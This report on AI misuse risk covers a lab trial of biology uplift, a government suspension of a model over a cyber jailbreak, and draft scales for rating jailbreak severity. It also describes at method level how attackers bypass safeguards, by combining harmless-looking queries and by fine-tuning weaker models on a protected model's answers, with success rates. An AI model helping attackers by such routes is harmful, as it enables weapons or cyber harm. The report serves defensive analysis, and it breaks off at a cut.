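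*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to directly estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. These figures are a useful summary of expert opinion, but there is no record of such epidemics to check them against.

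### A laboratory trial with novices

One of the guessed inputs, how much an unrestricted model helps a novice, can be measured experimentally. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had no safety classifiers.

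Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using AI. The main test was whether they could complete the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy.

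Four people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent), a difference far too small to be meaningful. More of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent, compared with 55.3 percent), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI slightly lowering a novice's chances or more than doubling them, but they make a tenfold improvement on such a task very unlikely.

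So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. They had planned for much higher success rates. In a companion study, forecasters expected 27 percent of people with AI to succeed and 12 percent of those without. Their guess for the AI group was about five times too high, so other inputs that experts have to guess may also be far off.

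The worked example assumed that the unrestricted model makes success ten times as likely, and that a safeguard removing 90 percent of the added risk would prevent 0.81 expected attacks per year. If the true multiplier were 1.4, the model would add only 0.04 expected attacks per year without a safeguard, and the same safeguard would prevent about 0.036. At 2.62, the top of the interval, it would prevent about 0.15. These comparisons are rough because a laboratory task is only part of an attack. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not carry out the tasks as one continuous project.

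The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results of a trial on laboratory skills. They also predicted that an outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future version of the trial found a fivefold improvement. They evidently think other obstacles would still stop many people who had acquired the skills.

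#### What the trial can say about newer models

The trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. How quickly its result goes out of date depends on why AI helped so little. If novices mainly lacked hands-on skill, a model with better answers might not help much more, but if the models gave them bad advice, newer models could help more by giving better advice.

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong. They also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. These findings make the trial less reassuring, though more accurate advice doesn't prove that novices would now succeed. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource,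 which suggests that demonstrations of physical technique mattered too.

AI already helped novices much more with work on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), concludes from the two results that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. It adds that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. The laboratory trial's estimate could therefore be too low for that group, even with the same models.

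Developers' own trials don't settle the matter. Anterola and colleagues report that people using Claude Opus 4 wrote plans that scored 1.82 times as high as those of a comparison group. The figure was 1.97 for Opus 4.5, but the later Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no uncertainty intervals, so these differences may be due to chance. In a small trial without laboratory work, novices scored lower with Beam, a model from the AI company Reflection, than with Kimi K3, another company's model (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). This suggests that releasing Beam adds little to the help already available, but it doesn't show how much help that is. Reflection says its laboratory trials of more capable models are at an early stage.

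### Why quiet years prove little

A developer can't check its estimate by counting attacks after release if attacks are very rare. Suppose the rates in the worked example are right, but only one person a year makes a serious attempt. The expected number of attacks is then 0.01 per year without the safeguard and 0.0019 with it. Ten years would probably pass without an attack in either case, since the chance of that is about 90 percent without the safeguard and 98 percent with it.

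A single real attack wouldn't show how much severe harm a safeguard prevents. Even a safeguard that removes 90 percent of the risk a model adds will sometimes fail, and some attackers will succeed without AI. Investigators could learn whether and how the attacker used the model, but they couldn't tell from one case whether the safeguard usually stops nine in ten attackers or five in ten.

Anterola and colleagues conclude that nobody can test biological risk models against past outcomes. There have been almost no sophisticated modern attacks, so analysts have never observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and casualty figures are hypothetical. More careful surveys can improve experts' estimates, but they can't provide data on real attacks.

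Estimates are easier to check for common harms. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. If only chance affected the count, it would typically vary by about 900 from year to year, so even a 1 percent fall, or roughly 8,600 complaints, would stand out. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) similarly notes that if a model forecasts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures don't change, analysts know they need to review the model.

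Besides chance, the number of complaints depends on people's willingness to report crimes and on what banks and police do. A developer would get better evidence by introducing a safeguard against fraud in some countries before others and comparing the trends. This comparison won't work for an attack that may never happen in any of those countries.

A developer shouldn't cite the absence of catastrophes as evidence that its safeguards work. It can reasonably say that red teamers with specified skills and time failed to get past the safeguards, and that, under stated assumptions, the safeguards remove most of the added risk.

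Near misses can provide some of the missing evidence. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends collecting data on them and small-scale harm to improve risk estimates. If monitoring staff catch five serious weapons projects in a year, the developer knows there were at least five attempts, but not how many the staff missed. A fall in the number caught could mean either that fewer people are trying or that more are escaping notice.

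### Should the estimate decide whether to release a model?

In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published draft guidance that recommended deciding whether to deploy a model by comparing its estimated risk with a risk threshold. Schuett, Williams and other GovAI researchers, writing in their own names, argue in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* that these estimates are still too unreliable to determine that decision.

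They would rely on capability thresholds like those developers already use, because a developer can test what a model can do more reliably than it can predict how much harm will follow. Risk estimates would help set these thresholds and be one consideration among several in the final decision.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that companies may have an incentive to produce low estimates. With so many uncertain inputs, a company could reach the answer it wants while appearing rigorous. In the worked example, changing the number of attempts from 300 to 100 is enough to get a model released, and no outsider could prove the change wrong. A regulator could make such manipulation harder by requiring outside assessors and asking different people to estimate different stages of an attack, so that no one person controls the result.

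There is also a good case for estimating risk. Expected deaths or damage can put different dangers on the same scale and so show whether a company is spending too much on one and too little on another, which a capability threshold can't do. A risk limit set in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that the risk it found is acceptable. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) argues that expected harm gives regulators a more concrete basis for agreement than capabilities do.

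Anterola and colleagues show a problem with companies setting capability thresholds separately. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI's policy required extra safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyber capabilities.

They also show that a very uncertain estimate can still support a decision. Using illustrative inputs, they estimate that public access to the most advanced models adds about $68 billion per year in cyber harm. Even if their starting figure for worldwide cybercrime were five times too high, the added harm would still be nearly $14 billion, far above their reference level of $1 billion. But the conclusion also depends on other guesses, and the calculation leaves out the help that models give defenders. For access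 limited to vetted users, the conclusion depends on the choice of inputs.

For biology, Anterola and colleagues concede that the evidence is too thin to set a numerical threshold. They also say that their cyber calculation doesn't determine release decisions, so in practice their position is close to that of Schuett and colleagues. Clymer and colleagues defend their own uplift model as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs that is still generally better than having none. They warn against handling this uncertainty by making every input pessimistic, because the developer would keep raising false alarms.

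A reasonable compromise is to base the decision on the estimate only when every plausible set of inputs leads to the same decision. If even optimistic inputs put the risk above the threshold, the developer should not release the model. If the decision depends on the assumed number of attackers, as it probably does for biological weapons, the developer should rely on capability tests and red teaming instead, and publish the assumptions so that others can challenge them.

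## Rating how serious a breach is

When someone reports a jailbreak after a model's release, the developer has to decide quickly whether it calls for a routine fix, an emergency response or withdrawing the model. Risk estimates made before release don't determine which response is right, and a government may be making the same decision. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, and there was no agreed scale for rating it.

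### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. That Friday, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, it received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the letter didn't explain the national security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The concern came from the Amazon researchers' report, which included vulnerabilities Fable 5 had found and code it had written to show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly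 all new releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen through a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave attackers no new capabilities. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and another company's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far weaker than Fable 5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted its product back on sale, but anyone with the Amazon report and access to those models can easily check the results by repeating the tests.

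The government's reasoning is harder to assess. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an analysis from a security newsletter, describes a straightforward concern that a jailbreak could turn a leading model into a source of offensive cyber capabilities for people who threaten national security. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the incident. By Anthropic's own account, the centre's researchers agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong.

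Anthropic and officials may have disagreed partly about what the Amazon report was evidence of. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by the few simple flaws it had revealed. An official could reasonably worry that the same technique, used on harder targets, might also reveal flaws that only Fable 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unusual abilities. But its review with the government and Amazon took about two weeks, so officials didn't have those results when they issued the directive.

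#### What outside experts thought

Outside experts disagreed too. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier on Security, 2026), treated the restriction on cyberattacks as broken within days of launch. Rich Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, were more cautious, calling the finding an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak" in AI Frontiers. According to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued that the emergency restrictions showed a need for predictable procedures and expert review, and he proposed an independent body to test advanced models.

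Whether a breach counts as a jailbreak depends on the definition. In a separate case the same month, an AI researcher posted what he presented as a jailbreak of Fable 5. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that it wasn't a jailbreak of the safety systems, because it had only stopped the model from refusing and had not defeated the separate classifiers. The spokesperson also said that a true jailbreak would have to give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. That definition excludes minor jailbreaks, although Anthropic itself used the term "minor jailbreak" later that month.

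The number of breaches doesn't measure how serious they are. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines*, from 0DIN, a company that catalogues jailbreaks, reports that 130 jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension cut short testing of Fable 5, and 0DIN expected its figure to rise. Even if the decline is real, 11 jailbreaks that expose harmless material matter less than one that lets a criminal shut down a hospital.

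On June 26, the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the export controls. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier. When Anthropic announced its return, it proposed that the industry agree on a scale for rating jailbreaks, and it published a draft soon afterwards.

### How Anthropic's draft scale works

Anthropic modelled its draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, on software security, where the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores each flaw from 0 to 10. The draft has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

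Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools can do the same | The output matches an expert's work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many distinct tasks |
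| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public, or almost anyone could find it |

Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows how to attack computers, while ease of weaponisation depends on how much the attacker needs to know about language models. A trick that anyone can copy from a forum scores high for ease, but it scores low for gain if it produces only what a beginner's hacking guide contains.

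Reliability also affects the capability gain score. If a jailbreak produces 50 supposed vulnerabilities and only two are real, an attacker needs expertise to find those two. Anthropic lowers the score in such cases because the model hasn't replaced that expertise.

Reviewers add the four scores, and the total determines the level. Adding makes sense if each point multiplies the danger of a jailbreak by the same factor, whichever axis it is on. For example, if each point triples the danger, two points for gain multiply it by nine and one point for breadth multiplies it by three, so the three points together multiply it by 27.

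With a sum of this kind, a jailbreak that adds no danger would still get points on other axes, so Anthropic has a separate rule for capability gain. If a jailbreak scores zero on that axis, reviewers stop and rate it CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon finding would be rated CJS-0.

The total is only provisional. Reviewers can raise the level if they think the calculation understates the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of good reasons to raise it:

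- the jailbreak has already produced something very dangerous, such as a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software;
- the developer can't fix it soon;
- it becomes much more dangerous in combination with other known jailbreaks.

#### Scoring an invented finding

Suppose a tester privately reports a jailbreak that gets a model to write a working exploit for one flaw in a popular mail server. Without the model, only leading specialists could have written the exploit. The tester spent four months developing the jailbreak, and it usually takes dozens of attempts to work.

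Capability gain scores 4, the maximum on that axis. Breadth scores 0 because the technique works on only one vulnerability, and discoverability scores 0 because the technique took months to find and the tester has kept it secret. If ease of weaponisation scores 1, the total is 5.

Suppose someone posts a jailbreak online that works on the first try for almost any cyber request but gives only slightly more help than existing tools. If each axis has a maximum of 4, the jailbreak scores 1 for capability gain and 4 on each of the other three axes, for a total of 13.

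The public trick's higher total is partly reasonable, since thousands of people could use it tomorrow. But it gives each of them very little, while the secret technique has produced a weapon against mail server software that many organisations depend on. Reviewers could correct the ranking by raising the secret technique's level but not by lowering the public trick's, so a developer that wanted to concentrate on the mail server might still have to treat both as urgent.

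Scores can also change after the first assessment. If the tester's notes leaked, the discoverability score would rise from 0 to 4 and the total from 5 to 9, though the technique would be the same. Developers therefore need to rerate an unfixed jailbreak when its circumstances change.

#### The same flaw in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the capability gain axis with Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used logging software. In its hypothetical, a jailbreak gets a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when it became public, and no other tool or model could have found it. The jailbreak rates as serious because it would have given an attacker a way into an enormous number of systems.

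Anthropic then imagines a jailbreak that gets a present-day model to find the same flaw. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the attacker gains nothing and the jailbreak rates CJS-0. The output is the same in both cases, but the baseline, meaning the tools an attacker could use instead, has changed.

A later assessment that uses newer tools as the baseline can reach a lower total without breaking the rule against lowering a score. That rule stops reviewers who feel a jailbreak is unimportant from overriding the calculation.

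### The Frontier Model Forum's version

Later in 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its own scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum wants a common method for measuring the severity of attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards and identifying the weaknesses that need attention. Anthropic helped found the Forum. Tom's Hardware found the two scales strikingly similar but had no confirmation that Anthropic contributed to the new one.

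The Forum's scale also has four components, each scored from 0 to 3:

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Abilities similar to those of a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to keep steering the model | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
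| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The components are grouped into severity and likelihood, and the final rating adds the two groups' scores. Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the remaining scores. If the ceiling works as Tom's Hardware describes it, the Forum's scale avoids the problem in the invented example, because an easy, well-known trick that gives attackers very little help couldn't reach a high rating on likelihood alone.

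Anthropic's scale bases its top score for capability gain on whether the output reaches an expert's level, while the Forum's bases it on how close the jailbroken model comes to the same model without safeguards. If a moderately capable model is slightly better than existing tools, a jailbreak that removed all its restrictions could score 3 out of 3 on the Forum's scale, even though no expert would learn much from the model. The same jailbreak would score low on Anthropic's scale.

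They also treat secrecy differently. Anthropic gives a discoverability score of 0 to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. The Forum looks at what it would take to find the technique, which seems the safer test. FAR.AI used random search to find jailbreaks for one model at an average cost of $58 each. One tester's promise of silence gives little protection if someone else can find the same technique for that price. In its draft, Anthropic does give a full score to techniques so easy to find that they might as well be public, but it doesn't specify which rule applies when an easy technique is also confidential.

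The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with a score of 0 can still cause harm, and that the developer should deal with it through ordinary measures, such as its usage policies. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

### What a single rating leaves out

The main reason to rate breaches is that some are inevitable. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published what Resilient Cyber describes as a proof that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every hostile prompt. The proof doesn't show how common or serious the successful prompts will be, so developers need a way to decide which breaches to fix first.

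The newsletter Resilient Cyber welcomes Anthropic's proposal but warns that software security spent two decades learning the limits of severity scores. A CVSS score describes how bad a flaw could be, but not whether criminals are using it or can reach the vulnerable system. The newsletter cites research that found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based rules with a method that considers more context.

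A rating for jailbreaks could have the same weakness. The newsletter Resilient Cyber compares a jailbreak of a customer service chatbot with the same jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's production systems. Only the agent could shut down a factory. The developer doesn't know what every customer has connected to its model, so customers would have to adjust the rating themselves, and Resilient Cyber predicts that most won't.

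This criticism applies more to some dangers than to others. If an outsider takes over a company's agent, the harm depends on what that agent can do. But a criminal could use even a chatbot with no access to other systems to write malicious software, because the harm then depends on what the model produces. Both draft scales seem better suited to the second case.

A rating also needs an agreed response. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate a power grid, Anthropic has promised to start putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it confirms the severity. It is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It hasn't announced how it would respond at each of the lower levels.

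The June suspension might therefore have happened even with a scale. Anthropic could have rated the Amazon finding CJS-0, and the government could have accepted the rating and still kept the directive, because the draft doesn't limit what a government may do. By August officials had a framework for testing new models, but Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that it isn't public and that critics still find the rules unclear. Developers without access to the rules can't tell which rating would lead to another suspension.

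### Developers rating their own failures

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers decide for themselves how severe a reported jailbreak is, often using unpublished criteria. Developers like to announce that their models have withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to play down a serious breach. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also report that the same finding may be rated top severity at one company and barely matter at another. Gleave's organisation tests models for developers before release. He says the developers listen to its findings but dispute the severity and set their own deadlines for fixes.

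Anthropic has answered part of this objection by publishing its criteria, so an outside expert can argue that a jailbreak deserves a higher score on a particular axis. The rule against lowering a calculated score also removes one way of playing down a breach.

It doesn't remove the easiest way, which is to score a jailbreak zero for capability gain at the start. That score depends on which other tools the developer tests, how hard it tries to get the same result from them, and whether it considers them widely available. In June, Anthropic made all three choices about a finding that had caused it to lose access to its own market. Its conclusion may well be correct, and the fact that so many models passed its test supports it. But a developer with weaker evidence could reach the same conclusion in the same way.

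Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and it would include the decision in published statistics, so regularly underrating breaches would damage its reputation. Resilient Cyber argues that the companies shouldn't own the scale at all and suggests moving the work to an industry body such as OWASP, a security organisation developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and admits to being biased.

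Governments differ on how much to trust a company's own assessment. Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* (2026) reports that the European Union emphasises several independent checks, while the United States relies mainly on standards set by companies and their industry. Outside assessors can also be biased, since a researcher may want a high rating to win attention or a reward. An appeals process that publishes its reasons would expose both exaggerated and understated ratings.

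### When the baseline rises

Both scales compare a jailbreak with the tools available at the time. This suits cybersecurity because, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, a capability that is advanced today may become routine defensive practice. A scale with a fixed baseline would still rate that practice as dangerous.

But the baseline can rise, and the capability gain can fall to zero, for two very different reasons. Defenders may have caught up, as they did with Log4Shell once scanners could detect it and software companies released patches. An attacker who finds the flaw today gains little because many systems are no longer vulnerable. Or another company may have released a model that gives attackers the same help, in which case the danger hasn't fallen.

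Weak safeguards at one company can improve another company's ratings. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum's comparison covers black-market services and other models with fewer safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of developing a cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24. If jailbroken models count as available tools, a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to do something a jailbroken Grok 4.5 can also do would score zero. Fable 5's developer would then have less reason to fix the breach.

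The logic can become circular. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and testers find a jailbreak for each. The first company rates the severity of its jailbreak as zero because attackers can already use the second company's model, and the second company does the same by pointing to the first. Both have followed the rules and neither fixes its jailbreak, although fixing both would have taken the capability away from attackers.

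Ratings against a moving baseline can also hide "risk creep". If each year's models gave attackers 20 percent more help than the last, no single year would look much worse, but the help would be about six times as great after ten years.

Developers could reduce these problems by publishing two ratings for each jailbreak. The first would compare the jailbroken model with the tools available at the time, which would help decide which breach to fix first. The second would compare it with the tools available on a fixed date, as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does with 2021, which would show whether breaches were becoming more dangerous. Developers could also leave other companies' jailbroken models out of the comparison, so that two firms couldn't each use the other's jailbroken model to rate their own breach as less serious. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk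 Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question, and neither new scale has resolved it.

### Does a cyber scale fit biology?

Anthropic and the Forum wrote their scales for cyberattacks, but a jailbreak for biological weapons could do far more harm. Anthropic says its assessments show that Fable 5 could give a malicious user biological capabilities available nowhere else. A serious biological jailbreak would therefore probably get past the capability gain step, where Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding ends. The scales' other axes fit biological jailbreaks less well.

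Breadth is a poor guide to how serious a jailbreak is in biology. Anthropic's breadth axis gives a 0 to a jailbreak that exposes one software vulnerability, which is usually reasonable because the owner can repair the flaw. A jailbreak that produced working instructions for one contagious pathogen would be just as narrow, but one pathogen could be enough to cause a pandemic.

Rating breaches by ease of weaponisation can understate how serious a biological jailbreak is. Someone with a working exploit may be able to use it within minutes, while someone with instructions for a pathogen still faces months of laboratory work. If reviewers count that work as effort, the biological jailbreak gets a low score and may rank below a moderately harmful cyber one. The delay probably gives the developer more time to respond, but it doesn't reduce the eventual harm.

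The moving baseline is also harder to defend for methods that harm the human body. Once a software flaw is public, the software's owner can fix it and send the fix to users. Nobody can make people's bodies resistant that quickly, so a dangerous method may stay almost as dangerous after thousands of people have learned it. A rating of zero because the method is already available elsewhere would be much less reassuring than it is for Log4Shell.

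Checking a model's output is also harder for weapons than for software exploits, because researchers can try an exploit on a copy of the software but can't safely make a weapon. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* says that cyber threats are arriving faster than others partly because AI development rewards skills that are easy to validate. It recommends that evaluators disclose the limits of their tests and not present a score as a complete measure of risk.

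An older scale, described in 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion*, rates breaches from 0 to 10 and covers illegal drugs, nerve agents, anthrax, misuse of gene editing and copyright infringement. It combines how much forbidden content a model produces with how widely the attack technique works and how easily an attacker can adapt it to other subjects. The content measure alone doesn't separate severe harm from mild harm, because a model that reproduced a Harry Potter book could score as high on it as one that gave complete instructions for spreading anthrax.

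A biological scale could keep Anthropic's four questions but change the rules for using the answers. A breach involving a single pathogen with pandemic potential could be rated critical whatever its breadth score, and the need for laboratory work could affect the deadline for a fix without lowering the severity. Anthropic's draft already lets reviewers raise a level when one output is dangerous enough, but relying on a reviewer's discretion is risky in the worst cases.

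### Who gets to hear about a breach

A scale is useful only if the people who find jailbreaks can report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete way to do this. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

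Google has argued that reporting programmes are the wrong solution because fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found that they could report a single bad answer but couldn't describe a technique, and had no guarantee that anyone would act on a report. They also argue that fixes are not always slow, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

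Anthropic's rules for reporting jailbreaks depend on the kind of harm. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a researcher has to gain admission to a paid programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Participants may not discuss a jailbreak outside the programme without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. For cyberattacks, anyone can report a jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing such an agreement. The cyberattack programme pays nothing, but researchers can tell other affected companies immediately and can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic.

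Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains this difference better than the severity of the risk does. Anthropic opened its cyber programme just after the government shut down its main product over a cyber jailbreak, and no comparable event has happened in biology.

Weapons jailbreaks also warrant more secrecy than cyber jailbreaks. A published cyber jailbreak becomes much less useful to attackers once the developer blocks it and software owners repair the flaws it exposed. A model's published instructions for making a nerve agent would remain useful even after the developer blocked the jailbreak. This justifies keeping the prompts and answers secret, but it is much harder to see why researchers should never be able to say that a serious breach existed, how severe it was and how long the company took to fix it.

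Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend an agreement along those lines. It would keep dangerous answers and complete prompts confidential but let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set period. It would also let them warn governments and other developers. Under the present agreements, they say, a researcher can't be sure whether they may tell a second company about a jailbreak that also works on its model, a restriction attackers don't face.

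They would eventually like an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, rate them on a common scale, warn all affected companies at once and publish figures on how long fixes take. Software security has had something similar since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center began passing vulnerability reports to the companies responsible. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process, though it depends on developers choosing to take part. A clearinghouse that received reports about every major model could also notice when two companies each excuse their breaches by pointing to the other, and ask both to fix them.

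## When milder harms add up to severe ones

Developers let milder misuse through, assuming it will stay mild. This assumption fails if someone can combine many harmless answers into help with a dangerous task, or if small harms become so common that they do more total damage than a disaster would. A safeguard may also only move severe misuse elsewhere, because someone blocked by one company can try another company's model. The scales for rating jailbreaks don't cover these problems, which can all occur without anyone jailbreaking the protected model.

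### Combining harmless answers

A classifier may judge every request correctly and still miss what a series of requests is for. Before a man set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, he asked ChatGPT how fast certain ammunition travels and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*). These questions don't show how much the answers helped him, but blocking them would mostly affect hunters and people planning a party.

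Brown and colleagues measured how much an attacker can gain by combining answers. They assembled 50 hard multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, which protected models tended to refuse and weak models without safeguards tended to get wrong. Their simulated attacker had one of these weak models and put harmless-looking questions to a protected one. The table gives the share of the 50 questions answered correctly:

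| Protected model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak tested | Combining harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |

Combining answers worked about as well as the best jailbreak on the two Claude models and far better on GPT-5, which was the most resistant to jailbreaks. Strong refusals therefore seem to protect much less against combining answers than against openly dangerous requests.

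The results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. They are also based on choosing the right option, which is easier than producing a whole procedure. The researchers counted an answer as correct if three strong models gave it, so some of the answers marked correct may be wrong. The safeguards still put the attacker at a disadvantage, because combining partial answers gave worse results than asking the protected model directly on questions it didn't refuse.

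#### What a weaker model can learn

A weaker model can also learn from a protected model's answers and keep what it has learned. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, studied how much downloadable models without safeguards gain in this way from answers that a protected model is allowed to give. They tested the models on eight tasks related to chemical weapons and reported the gain as a share of the gap between the two models:

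**share of gap recovered = (weaker model's new score − its old score) / (protected model's unrestricted score − weaker model's old score)**

For example, if the weaker model scored 1 and the stronger one 5, a rise to 2.5 would recover 37.5 percent of the gap. The four weaker models recovered between 24.7 and 38.8 percent. Learning from chemistry textbooks or from their own answers helped them much less or made them worse, so most of the gain seems to have come from the protected model.

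Safeguards reduced the gain by about a third. A model that learned from openly dangerous answers recovered 50.9 percent of the gap, compared with 33.7 percent for one that learned from harmless answers. A stricter system didn't do noticeably better. An early version of Anthropic's classifiers refused 99.92 percent of the harmless chemistry questions the researchers first tried, but other answers it permitted still led to a gain of 49.0 percent, compared with 47.2 percent for a model without those classifiers. The developer would have to refuse a great many everyday questions to close this route.

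The gain was also larger when the protected model was newer. With answers from Claude 4 Opus, the best of the weaker models closed 71.1 percent of its original gap with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Releasing a better model with the same safeguards may therefore make downloadable models more dangerous too.

These figures come from only eight tasks, all in chemistry. An AI model graded the answers. It agreed with human specialists in 88 percent of comparisons but lowered the score for only about half of the mistakes that the researchers had planted. A single mistake can ruin a chemical procedure, so recovering 39 percent of a gap in test scores doesn't mean recovering 39 percent of the danger. Subjects further from the target helped much less, and one recovered only 7.4 percent of the gap. The weaker models still fell well short of the best protected ones.

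Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that developers could vet users of advanced scientific capabilities, and companies could test how much a downloadable model might gain before they release it. Anthropic's classifier for distillation, which looks for people collecting Fable 5's answers to train another model, might catch some attempts. It would have to recognise the pattern of collection, because the answers look ordinary.

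#### Looking across many requests

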